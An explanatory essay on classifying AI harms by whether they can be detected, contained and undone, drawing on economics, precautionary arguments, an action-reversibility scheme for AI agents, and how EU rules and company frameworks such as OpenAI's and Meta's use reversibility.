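# Classifying AI harms by whether they can be detected, contained and undone

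## What does it mean to say that a harm can be undone?

Artificial intelligence can cause or enable harms as different as a convincing scam call, a break-in at a hospital's computers and an engineered pandemic. People mostly compare such harms by size, but the harms also differ in what anyone can do about them once they have begun.

If a thief buys a $400 phone with a stolen card number, the cardholder can complain and the bank can reverse the charge. A week later the account has the same balance as before, so the financial harm has been undone. If a hospital clerk sends a patient's psychiatric notes to the wrong mailing list and two hundred strangers read them, the clerk can delete the message and the hospital can apologise and pay compensation. The loss of privacy remains, because nobody can make the strangers forget what they read.

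### Detecting, containing and undoing

Detecting a harm means learning of it. The *detection time* runs from the start of the harm until someone able to respond knows of it. *Containment* means stopping a harm from growing or spreading, whether or not anyone repairs the damage already done. *Undoing* a harm means repairing that damage.

Detecting, containing and undoing a harm can each happen without the others. The hospital detects its leak within minutes but can do little more. A fire brigade can keep a fire from spreading to the neighbouring houses but cannot restore the house that burned. Containment does not require detection, since a company that changes every password once a month will sometimes lock out an intruder it never noticed. Technicians can also undo a harm without containing it, as when they restore a firm's files from backup while the intruder still has a working password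 and wrecks the files again that night. A library that resets its public computers to a clean copy of their software every evening undoes tampering that no one has noticed.

### Reversible, recoverable, compensable, irremediable

A harm is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state. It is *recoverable* if the affected person, institution or society can function again, even if some loss is permanent. It is *compensable* if it can't be undone, but something of acceptable value, usually money, can make up for it. It is *irremediable* if no feasible measure can restore what the victim lost or make up for it. The *residual harm* is whatever remains lost after every available repair.

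Several of these labels can apply to one event. Suppose a fire destroys a publisher's warehouse. The insurer pays for the building and the stock, so that part of the loss is compensable. The publisher rents another warehouse and resumes shipping books, so the business has recovered. The fire also destroyed the only copies of a dead author's letters, and that loss is the residual harm.

Lawyers have long distinguished restoring what a victim lost from paying for it. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), written for victims of grave human-rights violations, describe restitution as returning victims to their original situation, for example by restoring their liberty, job or home. Compensation covers damage that can be assessed in economic terms, including lost schooling and moral damage. Recovery is a looser idea. *The Sendai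 Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), defines it as restoring or improving a community's livelihoods, health and assets, so a flooded town that rebuilds on higher ground has recovered without going back to what it was.

The border between compensable and irremediable is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what counts as acceptable. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article on small island states whose residents may lose their homeland, uses the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between two kinds of compensation. One replaces means, as when a new house lets a family go on living as it did. The other displaces ends, by paying for a different life that is supposed to be as good. The article argues that both fail for a homeland, and that paying people to want something else can add to the injury. The legal scholar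 Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also allows that a loss can be irreparable when something can be done about it, but not enough. The person who lost something and the person who pays will often disagree about what is enough. Still, a loss that money cannot make good need not be infinitely bad. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that people routinely give up irreplaceable things for other things.

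### Whose loss, and over what period

It makes little sense to call an event reversible without saying whose loss is meant. A patient's death is irreversible for the patient, but the hospital goes on treating others and society recovers. The three levels that matter most are the victim, the institution and society.

A harm can be undone at a lower level but remain at a higher one, or the reverse. When the bank refunded the $400, it undid the cardholder's loss, but the bank or the shop then bore that loss instead. A hospital may restore all its records after a cyberattack, while a patient whose operation came too late never recovers. And banks could refund every victim of phone fraud, but society would still be worse off if people stopped trusting any call from a bank.

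Whether a harm can be undone also depends on the time scale. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. If a felled forest needs eighty years to regrow, its loss is irreversible for the people who used to walk in it, even though the forest can eventually regrow. The IPCC definition counts only natural processes, so for most human harms one has to include deliberate repair as well. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may lie on a continuum, where the useful question is how much restoration would cost.

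He also warns that any loss is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs one way. The cardholder, for example, will never get back the afternoon spent on the phone to the bank. If that were enough to make a harm irreversible, every harm would be, and the term would be useless for classification. Before calling a harm irreversible, one therefore has to specify what was lost, who lost it and the period being considered.

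### Damage, cause and capability

Suppose someone uses AI software to clone a woman's voice and posts a recording in which she seems to confess to theft. Her employer fires her. Undoing the damage means restoring her job and reputation. Withdrawing the cause means taking the recording down. Removing the capability means making sure the forger cannot do it again, which would require deleting the software from the forger's computer and from everywhere the forger could download it.

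Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others. The website can delete the recording in a minute, and the woman may still be out of work a year later. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI systems that work under light supervision, gives similar examples from software. Restoring a file on one's own machine does not recall a version already released, and cancelling a command does not delete data that someone has copied. The paper concludes that one should judge an undo by its consequences. The UN General Assembly also lists restitution separately from ending a continuing violation and guaranteeing that it will not recur. However, its guarantees are reforms, such as stronger independent courts, that make a repeat less likely but still possible, and removing a capability outright is much harder.

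### Reversibility and severity

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Small | A restaurant charges a card twice for a $20 meal and refunds the second charge | A patient loses a wisdom tooth |
| Large | Thieves take $500 million from a bank, and the receiving banks freeze the money and return all of it | A new disease kills a million people |

Losing a wisdom tooth, Sunstein's example, is permanent, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Most people would rather lose one than live through the $500 million theft, even if they knew the money would be recovered. Severity and reversibility do overlap, since permanence is part of what makes a harm serious. For example, 200 deaths are worse than 200 illnesses partly because the sick can recover. But ranking harms by size alone would not show which of the large ones people can still do something about after they start.

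### The recovery condition

Often that comes down to speed. The *recovery window* is the time from the start of a harm until containment or repair is no longer possible. Write D for the detection time, C for the containment time (from detection until the harm stops growing) and W for the recovery window. A response can work only if

D + C < W

Suppose a clerk pays $200,000 to a fraudster posing as a supplier, and the fraudster plans to move the money out of reach after 36 hours. The clerk notices after 20 hours, and the banks need 10 more to freeze the account, so the freeze succeeds with six hours to spare. If the fraudster instead moves the money after 25 hours, the same response is too slow. If the clerk finds out only at the end of the month, even an instant freeze comes too late, so spending money on faster freezing would not help.

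The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A bank that has six hours to act may still lack the legal power to freeze anything. For the psychiatric notes, W is close to zero because they stop being secret as soon as the first stranger reads them. A firm that responds slowly to one fraud can at least learn to respond faster to the next. A *single-shot harm* doesn't allow this, because its first full occurrence leaves society unable to apply the lesson to a second attempt.

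The inequality has a forerunner in computer security. Schwartau, a security writer, proposed that a system is secure if P > D + R, where P is how long its protection lasts, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. In the worked example, a jeweller's window holds for no time, the alarm sounds within a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive. That leaves 121 seconds of exposure, and the owner has to ask how much jewellery a thief can take in that time. Protection time ends when the attacker gets through, while a recovery window may stay open long afterwards. Exposure still matters, because a response can satisfy the recovery condition and still leave a great deal of damage from before it took effect.

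Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real values of these times in a public database of data breaches up to 2016. Exact figures were scarce, but four breaches had them for both copying the data and discovering the intrusion. The thieves took between two days and two months to get data out, and the owners took between ten days and a year to notice. The copying came first in all four. Four old cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show the usual problem with secrets, which is that the data is taken before anyone begins to respond.

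Their data also show why an average detection time can mislead. Over 150 incidents the mean was 198 days, yet owners discovered about a third within 60 days. In the clerk example, if half of all such frauds came to light after 4 hours and half after 60, the firm would get its money back half the time, because 4 hours plus 10 for the freeze is within the 36-hour window. But the average detection time would be 32 hours, and adding 10 gives 42, which suggests that the firm never gets its money back. The relevant figure is the share of cases in which D + C is less than W.

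### A small exact model: what an AI agent can take back

These ideas become precise enough to test when applied to AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools. An agent may edit files, change a database or send messages, and its operator wants to know which of these actions it can take without asking. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adapts an approach from 1980s database research, in which engineers paired the steps of a long transaction with further steps that compensate for them. The paper calls an action compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leads to an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or compensating would take a prohibitive amount of resources.

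Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, use five classes and attach a suggested rule to each:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Write back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, reaches an accepted equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
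| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation exists | Never act alone |

Exact restoration requires three things. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The principal (the actor whose powers are under assessment) must already be able to restore that state without help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

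The last requirement explains why a backup cannot undo a disclosure. A backup holds the earlier state of a file, but a disclosure changes what other people know, which a backup cannot restore. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4 even where the sender can delete the message, and they do not let any operator lower the class of a disclosure. Under the requirement about the principal, the reversed card charge probably belongs in R3, because the cardholder cannot reverse it without the bank. The scheme grades harms by what one actor can repair alone, so an R3 harm may still be fully reversible with the help of institutions such as banks.

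Their experiments also showed that undoing an agent's action can destroy work done afterwards. In one, an agent edited a text file, another writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the file, this recovered the original text exactly but erased the other writer's work. The same problem occurred in a database, where the agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but destroyed the row. A procedure that removed only the agent's edit preserved the other writer's paragraph in all four versions of the text file. When the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, the procedure stopped without altering the file, so the agent's mistake remained.

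These files were tiny and artificial, so they show that this can happen but not how often. They still add a condition to the definition of a reversible harm. Restoring the earlier state undoes a harm only if nobody has built anything worth keeping on the altered state. People keep building on it until the mistake is corrected, which is one way a recovery window closes.

How well people can apply such classes is much less clear. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, rating 148 and leaving two open for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. These figures don't measure agreement between independent judges, because the only reviewer was a coauthor, who approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI system's proposals. They also can't be used to estimate how accurate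 the drafts are, because nobody established the right answers and the sample deliberately included every tool from the two smallest classes.

The mismatches were concentrated in the three middle classes, where 17 of 80 ratings matched, compared with 58 of 68 in the two extreme classes, R0 and R4. The review moved 30 of the 31 tools that the draft had classed as restorable to a worse class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could make the repair.

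## Why treat an irreversible harm differently from a large one?

Classifying harms by whether they can be undone is useful only if it changes what people should do. Economists, probability theorists and scholars of technology policy have each argued that it does. Their arguments depend on different conditions, so one that works for a forest may not work for an epidemic.

### The value of waiting to learn

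The economic argument goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Their example, as Sunstein describes it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. They can keep the forest this year and still log it next year, but they cannot undo the logging. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

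Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it yields nothing in the second period and does damage of 60. Between the two periods, everyone learns whether it is harmful, even if no one has launched it.

| Choice in period one | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, and withdraw on bad news | 10 + 10 | 10 + 0 | 18 |
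| Launch, with no way to withdraw | 10 + 10 | 10 − 60 | 6 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 + 10 | 0 + 0 | 8 |

If the makers can withdraw the technology, they should launch at once, because launching is worth 18 and waiting is worth 8. Launching is worth only 6 if they can't withdraw it, so they should then wait. The possible damage is 60 in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at the size of the harm would have no reason to treat them differently.

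An analyst who ignores what could be learned by waiting will get the irreversible version wrong. Without new information, launching in period two has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so someone who waited would never launch, and waiting seems to be worth 0. The analyst therefore recommends launching now, because 6 is more than 0.

The missing quantity is the *quasi-option value*. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) defines it as the value of waiting when one expects to learn, minus the value of waiting when one does not. Here it is 8 − 0 = 8. Launching is worth 6 more than never launching, which is less than 8, so the makers should wait. Traeger's full rule also counts the value of being able to launch later without having learned anything, which is zero in this case. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the same name for how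 much more waiting is worth than the best immediate commitment, which is 8 − 6 = 2. Both definitions lead to the same choice.

Irreversibility alone does not rule out a launch in this example. Waiting is better because it gives up a benefit of 10 to avoid expected damage of 12. If the damage were 40 instead of 60, waiting would avoid only 8, and the makers should launch even though they could never withdraw. If they could withdraw, but at a loss of 30, an immediate launch would still be worth 12, more than waiting.

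Timing matters more. Suppose the damage of 60 occurs in period one, before anyone learns of it. The makers can still withdraw the technology afterwards, but the launch is now worth only 6, the same as if they could not. The ability to withdraw has value only if they learn of the damage before it occurs, which is the recovery condition in economic terms.

The value of waiting also depends on where the learning comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not development went ahead. That is reasonable for a forest, which botanists can study while it stands, but the effects of some technologies can be learned only by using them. If nobody would learn anything by waiting, then waiting is worth 0, as the OECD chapter also concludes, and the analyst who said "launch" was right.

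There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values are in practice. The chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. In a survey by Corrigan and colleagues about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people valued deferring the choice for a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey covered only one lake and 158 respondents, so I would not generalise from that figure.

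For choices that come in degrees, such as how much of a forest to clear, economists have also qualified the argument for keeping options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Many governments have adopted a less formal version of the argument, the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) connects this principle to option theory. Under its Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should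 pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

Sunstein also offers a useful criticism of the principle. He argues that because every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, people who invoke irreversibility must mean something more specific, and he considers two possibilities. The first is that a decision destroys flexibility that later knowledge would make valuable, which supports spending more on caution. The second is that the thing lost is unique, as a species is, and not interchangeable with money. Uniqueness affects how people should think about a loss, but does not by itself determine how much they should spend to prevent it. In both cases the loss must also be serious, as courts require before granting a preliminary injunction.

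His other objection, that delay can be irreversible too, is harder to meet. If a government holds up an oil project for five years, nobody will ever have that oil in those five years. The two-period example already counts the benefit of 10 lost by waiting, but real delays may lose more than the obvious benefit. Suppose the technology is a drug, and some patients die in period one because they can't get it. If the example's figures leave out those deaths, and the deaths add a loss of more than 2, the makers should launch the drug even though they can never withdraw it.

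People who accept option theory can still disagree about climate policy. Sunstein reports that Judge Richard Posner argued for cutting emissions early, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere and early cuts give us the option of stopping warming more cheaply later. Other writers argued for smaller cuts on the grounds that money spent on equipment to reduce emissions is also irreversible. Sunstein favours stronger cuts because of his estimate of the losses on each side. Option theory alone does not favour either policy. Anyone who applies the precautionary principle by looking for the irreversible option will usually find that more than one option is irreversible.

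### Repeated exposure to ruin

The argument from probability concerns what happens when people take the same kind of risk many times. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, begin with a gambler who loses everything and so cannot return to the game. They call such an outcome *ruin*. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is

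(1 − p)^n

Taking a 1% risk once leaves a 99% chance of survival, but taking it 100 times leaves about 37%. Even if the risk is one in ten thousand, the chance of survival falls to half after roughly 6,900 exposures.

Recoverable losses are different because a business can budget for them. If a shop posts 10,000 parcels worth $50 each, and each has a 1% chance of being lost, it will lose about 100, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. It can cover the expected loss by adding 50 cents to each price, and continue trading.

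When a risk includes ruin, the average outcome can hide what happens to most of the people who take it. A gambler might repeatedly make a bet that has a 99% chance of increasing their fortune by 5% and a 1% chance of wiping it out. Each bet has a positive expected return. After 100 bets, the average fortune across a large crowd of such gamblers is about 48 times what they started with, yet 63% of them have nothing. The average is high because the survivors each have about 131 times their stake, but there is only one humanity, so it can't average its losses with the gains of others.

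Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The formula alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it assumes that each exposure adds an independent risk of the same size. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of being fatal at first use and is otherwise always safe. Using it 100 times leaves a 99% chance of survival, because all the risk lies in the first use. The risk may also fall as people get better at managing it. If it starts at 1% and halves with each use, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. The argument is stronger against a standing policy of accepting small risks of ruin than against any single decision.

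They also reach the same conclusion another way. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite, and any non-zero probability of it then outweighs every finite benefit. But if launching a technology and forgoing it both carry some tiny chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm and can't be compared this way. The survival formula still allows a comparison, because people can choose the option with the lower probability of ruin.

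They answer the objection that the precautionary principle would cause paralysis by limiting it to harms that can spread through the whole system. It does not apply to crossing the road, for example, because one pedestrian's mistake does not cause everyone else to make it. This answer works well for everyday risks, but less well when inaction might also be ruinous. In such cases they generally prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention, because interventions have side effects. They put small-scale nuclear power under ordinary risk management but apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, arguing that crops can spread uncontrollably. But a crop could spread without causing ruin, and the mathematics cannot show that a modified plant would cause a global collapse.

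Their point about evidence is more persuasive. People who wait for direct proof of ruin will get it too late to use. A record of survival is also weak reassurance, because someone facing a 3% risk of ruin each time would still have about a one in 20 chance of surviving 100 exposures. Waiting to learn more about such a harm helps only if the knowledge can come from something other than the disaster itself, such as theory, a contained experiment or a smaller accident.

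### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people who demand such knowledge in advance often make themselves less safe. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he contrasts two ways of dealing with risk. *Anticipation* means preventing harms before they occur, and *resilience* is the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties afterwards.

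Wildavsky favored resilience partly because possible harms are endless compared with those that have occurred, and a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need when something unforeseen goes wrong. It also learns less, since early versions of a technology are rarely reliable and engineers improve them by finding their faults. He quotes the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "inaction is also action". He would still have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous harms and kept a variety of energy sources, so that no single failure could do too much damage. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he also accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but holds that resilience is usually better.

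Resilience requires survivors who have the means to respond. Wildavsky mocked the refusal to take risks by likening it to the gangster-film threat that your first mistake will be your last, but the threat is accurate for a harm that allows no second try. His position is closer to that of Taleb and colleagues than it first appears, since they also credit progress to tinkering in which mistakes stay bounded. They write that "local failure serves as information for improvement", while global failure does not.

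The two-period example can show when trial and error stops working. Suppose that nobody learns anything by waiting, but that a launch at a tenth of full scale would reveal the truth. If the damage shrinks in proportion to the launch, the trial is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, which beats both a full launch at 6 and waiting at 0. If even a small launch can do the full damage, as the release of a contagious organism might, the trial is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −3. It then carries the full risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit, and is worse than a full launch or waiting.

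David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, asked how to keep mistakes correctable. He described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology early in its life, when they do not know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, whose effect on air quality nobody could foresee in 1908. Decades later, when everyone could see the pollution, whole societies depended on cars. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his remedy, which is to prefer *corrigible* decisions. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can also repair quickly and cheaply.

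Designers can partly choose how reversible a technology is. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge identified several features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Many small power stations are easier to change than a few huge ones, though the small ones give up economies of scale. In the two-period example, making an irreversible technology withdrawable would raise the value of the best choice from 8 to 18, so designers should be willing to spend up to 10 to do it.

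Croy objects that nobody can work out such a price early on, when Collingridge himself says that the consequences are unknown. The figure of 10 depends on a 20% chance of harm. If the chance were 2%, an irreversible launch would be worth 18.6 and a withdrawable one 19.8, so the ability to withdraw would be worth only 1.2. Mistakes may also be rare or trivial, and always paying for more corrigibility would then waste money that could have gone to the technology's purpose. Croy answers that most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People could predict far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. Where knowledge is scarce, he recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

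## Which existing risk classifications use reversibility, and what do they decide with it?

Regulators, AI companies and researchers have all included some version of reversibility in their lists of AI risks, but they use different words for it and use it to decide different things. In one scheme it affects which victims a company should help first, and in another it affects how many days a company has to file a report.

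### From human rights to the EU AI Act

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) ask companies to judge the severity of a human-rights abuse by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediable character is the limits on returning victims to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. A harm therefore counts as remediable if money can put victims in an equivalent situation.

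Irremediability also affects which abuses a company should address first. If it cannot address them all at once, it should begin with the most severe and those that delay would make irremediable. Suppose a factory discovers that it has underpaid 500 workers and that solvent fumes are damaging the lungs of five others. It should deal with the fumes first, because it can pay the wages next month with interest, but by then the lung damage may be permanent.

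HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted it in 2024. Assessors consider scale, scope, probability and reversibility. Read literally, "reversibility" is stricter than the UN wording. For example, an employer can remedy a wrongful dismissal by paying damages, but can reverse it only by giving the job back.

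The EU AI Act regulates certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and Article 7 lets the European Commission add more. One criterion for adding a use is how far its outcomes are "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. If a bank's software rejects a loan application because of the applicant's ethnicity, the Act would not treat the outcome as easily reversible, even if the bank approved the loan the next morning. This rule stops a company from arguing that an appeals button makes its system low-risk. But the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so the criterion is nearly useless for telling one candidate use from another.

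### The EU code and its deadlines

The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, and in July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code that gives their developers one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, is for developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters expected only five to 15 companies to fall under it. Those that sign agree to look for *systemic risks*, which are risks specific to the most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale. Six further characteristics count towards calling a risk systemic:

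- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It has high velocity, so it may outpace attempts to reduce it.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is "difficult or impossible to reverse".
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

For this purpose, a risk is difficult to reverse if it causes lasting changes that are permanent or would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair.

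These characteristics, though prominent, have limited influence. Four risks count as systemic for every signatory regardless of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do. Reversibility can help decide only whether other risks also count as systemic. Developers then estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but reversibility is not a separate factor in that estimate.

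Signatories also agree to report serious incidents involving their models to the authorities:

| Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 2 days | A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including weight exfiltration |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |

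The deadlines run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so they don't limit how long detection can take. A developer that discovers an incident after six months and reports it the next day has complied.

Only the trigger for the two-day deadline mentions irreversibility, and more permanent harms do not always have shorter deadlines. A death cannot be undone, yet the developer has ten days to report it, twice as long as for a security breach. The order may better reflect urgency, since a failing power grid can do more damage every hour and early warning may help officials limit it.

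The AI Act uses the word "irreversible" in its definition of a serious incident, and this affects how soon developers must report some disruptions. If early reporting is meant to bring in outside help, the word is in the wrong place, because help is most useful while the damage can still be repaired. Suppose a faulty AI system blacks out a region and engineers expect to restore power in nine days. The disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible, so the developer could wait for one of the later deadlines. In other cases, engineers may not know by the two-day deadline whether they can repair the equipment. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, aligns its own definition with the Act's.

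Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object that most reporting rules wait for harm to occur. Under the AI Act, they point out, an event counts as a serious incident only once it has harmed someone or something, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, counts stolen model weights only once the theft has led to death, injury or property damage. But a developer who discovers that its weights were copied usually can't see what the thieves do with them. The EU code partly addresses this problem, because the breach itself triggers the five-day deadline.

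Gomez and colleagues would go further and escalate three kinds of event internationally without waiting for harm: a model assisting with CBRN weapons, weight exfiltration, and a developer losing control of a model. They cite as precedent the rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. They consider this justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the cause and the resulting harm.

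### Which risks the companies single out

OpenAI uses a related idea to decide which dangerous capabilities to track most closely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
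- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

The last criterion is easy to meet because a harm qualifies if it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Only harms that are both slow and remediable are excluded. For example, a cyberattack that stopped card payments across Europe for a week and cost businesses $300 billion would qualify because the harm is immediate, even if the banks later restored every account.

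Including fast harms makes sense because most of the damage may occur before anyone can respond. But it also means people can't tell from OpenAI's list of tracked risks which ones society could recover from.

OpenAI uses reversibility to help decide which capabilities to track, but not how strict their safeguards should be. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, the thresholds for safeguards depend on what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

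An irremediable harm can also be left off the list because it is hard to study openly. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate group of "research categories", explaining that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside classified settings.

The same revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It did not specify which criterion they failed. It said it would address these risks by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating misuse.

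*Fortune* reported criticism of the decision that April. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, considered it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children or those in authoritarian states. A further objection concerns the fifth criterion. If propaganda wears away public trust over several years, the harm is not instantaneous, so whether it qualifies depends on whether anyone can rebuild that trust. OpenAI did not address this in its explanation.

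OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers persuasion again, as harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Its severity threshold is much lower and includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its definition of systemic risk sets no condition on how quickly harm occurs or whether it can be remedied.

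For manipulation, however, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no capability thresholds. It expects measures taken after release, such as monitoring, to work better than testing before release, but they will only do so if the company can detect manipulation and contain it in time. OpenAI also kept the *Preparedness Framework*, so the new document did not restore persuasion as a tracked category.

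OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published two months before OpenAI's own framework, influenced its five criteria. Like OpenAI, Meta requires an outcome to be instantaneous or irremediable, in nearly the same words, and its description of a catastrophe includes potentially irreversible harm. OpenAI's main addition was to make measurability a separate criterion.

Anthropic asks its Claude models to weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be when deciding whether to help with a risky request. The constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses to train them also lists other factors, including the probability of harm and the number of people affected. It gives no scale for weighing them, so Claude has to judge each case. Waghmare and Sufi, by contrast, proposed classes for the actions of AI agents, with a fixed rule for each level.

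### Reversibility as one property among many

Researchers who build general taxonomies of harm often list reversibility without using it to decide anything. Perset and Aranda collect 11 dimensions of harm from more than 30 frameworks and laws, and give reversibility only two values, reversible and irreversible. A payroll error that takes a day to correct and a polluted lake that takes 40 years to clean would both be "reversible".

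Their definition of an *AI disaster* is more informative. It is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. This is a test of recoverability, and the result depends on who suffers the harm. The same hospital software failure could be a disaster in a country with three hospitals but manageable in one with 3,000.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a set of questions from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), lists recoverability alongside severity, probability and time sensitivity. The participants acknowledged disagreement about all four. They asked how society could recover from each risk and at what cost, but proposed no way to measure recoverability.

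*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks 11 categories of harm by reversibility, from environmental harm as the least reversible to financial harm as the most. Damage to physical infrastructure is the second least reversible and bodily harm the third. Engineers can rebuild a bridge, so it is odd to rank infrastructure damage as less reversible than bodily harm, which includes death. Khan and Prithula explain that a collapse can also kill people, but those deaths are bodily harm. The categories are also too broad to rank, since bodily harm covers both a cut finger and a death.

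Some columns in their table also appear to be misaligned. In eight of the 11 rows, the explanatory note describes a different category. The note for physical infrastructure, for example, is about data breaches. Khan and Prithula seem to have sorted some columns by rank and left others in their original order. The ratings of how long each harm lasts also seem to be in the wrong rows, so they are unreliable as printed.

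Khan and Prithula's comparison of 11 ethical theories is more useful. They report that utilitarians give reversibility great weight, because lasting harm adds up to more suffering. Deontologists, who judge acts by moral duties, and rights theorists give it little weight, because a violation remains wrong even after someone repairs the damage. This is compatible with the UN Guiding Principles, which are about rights but treat irremediable abuses as urgent, because reversibility can affect which wrongs to deal with first even if it doesn't affect whether an act was wrong.

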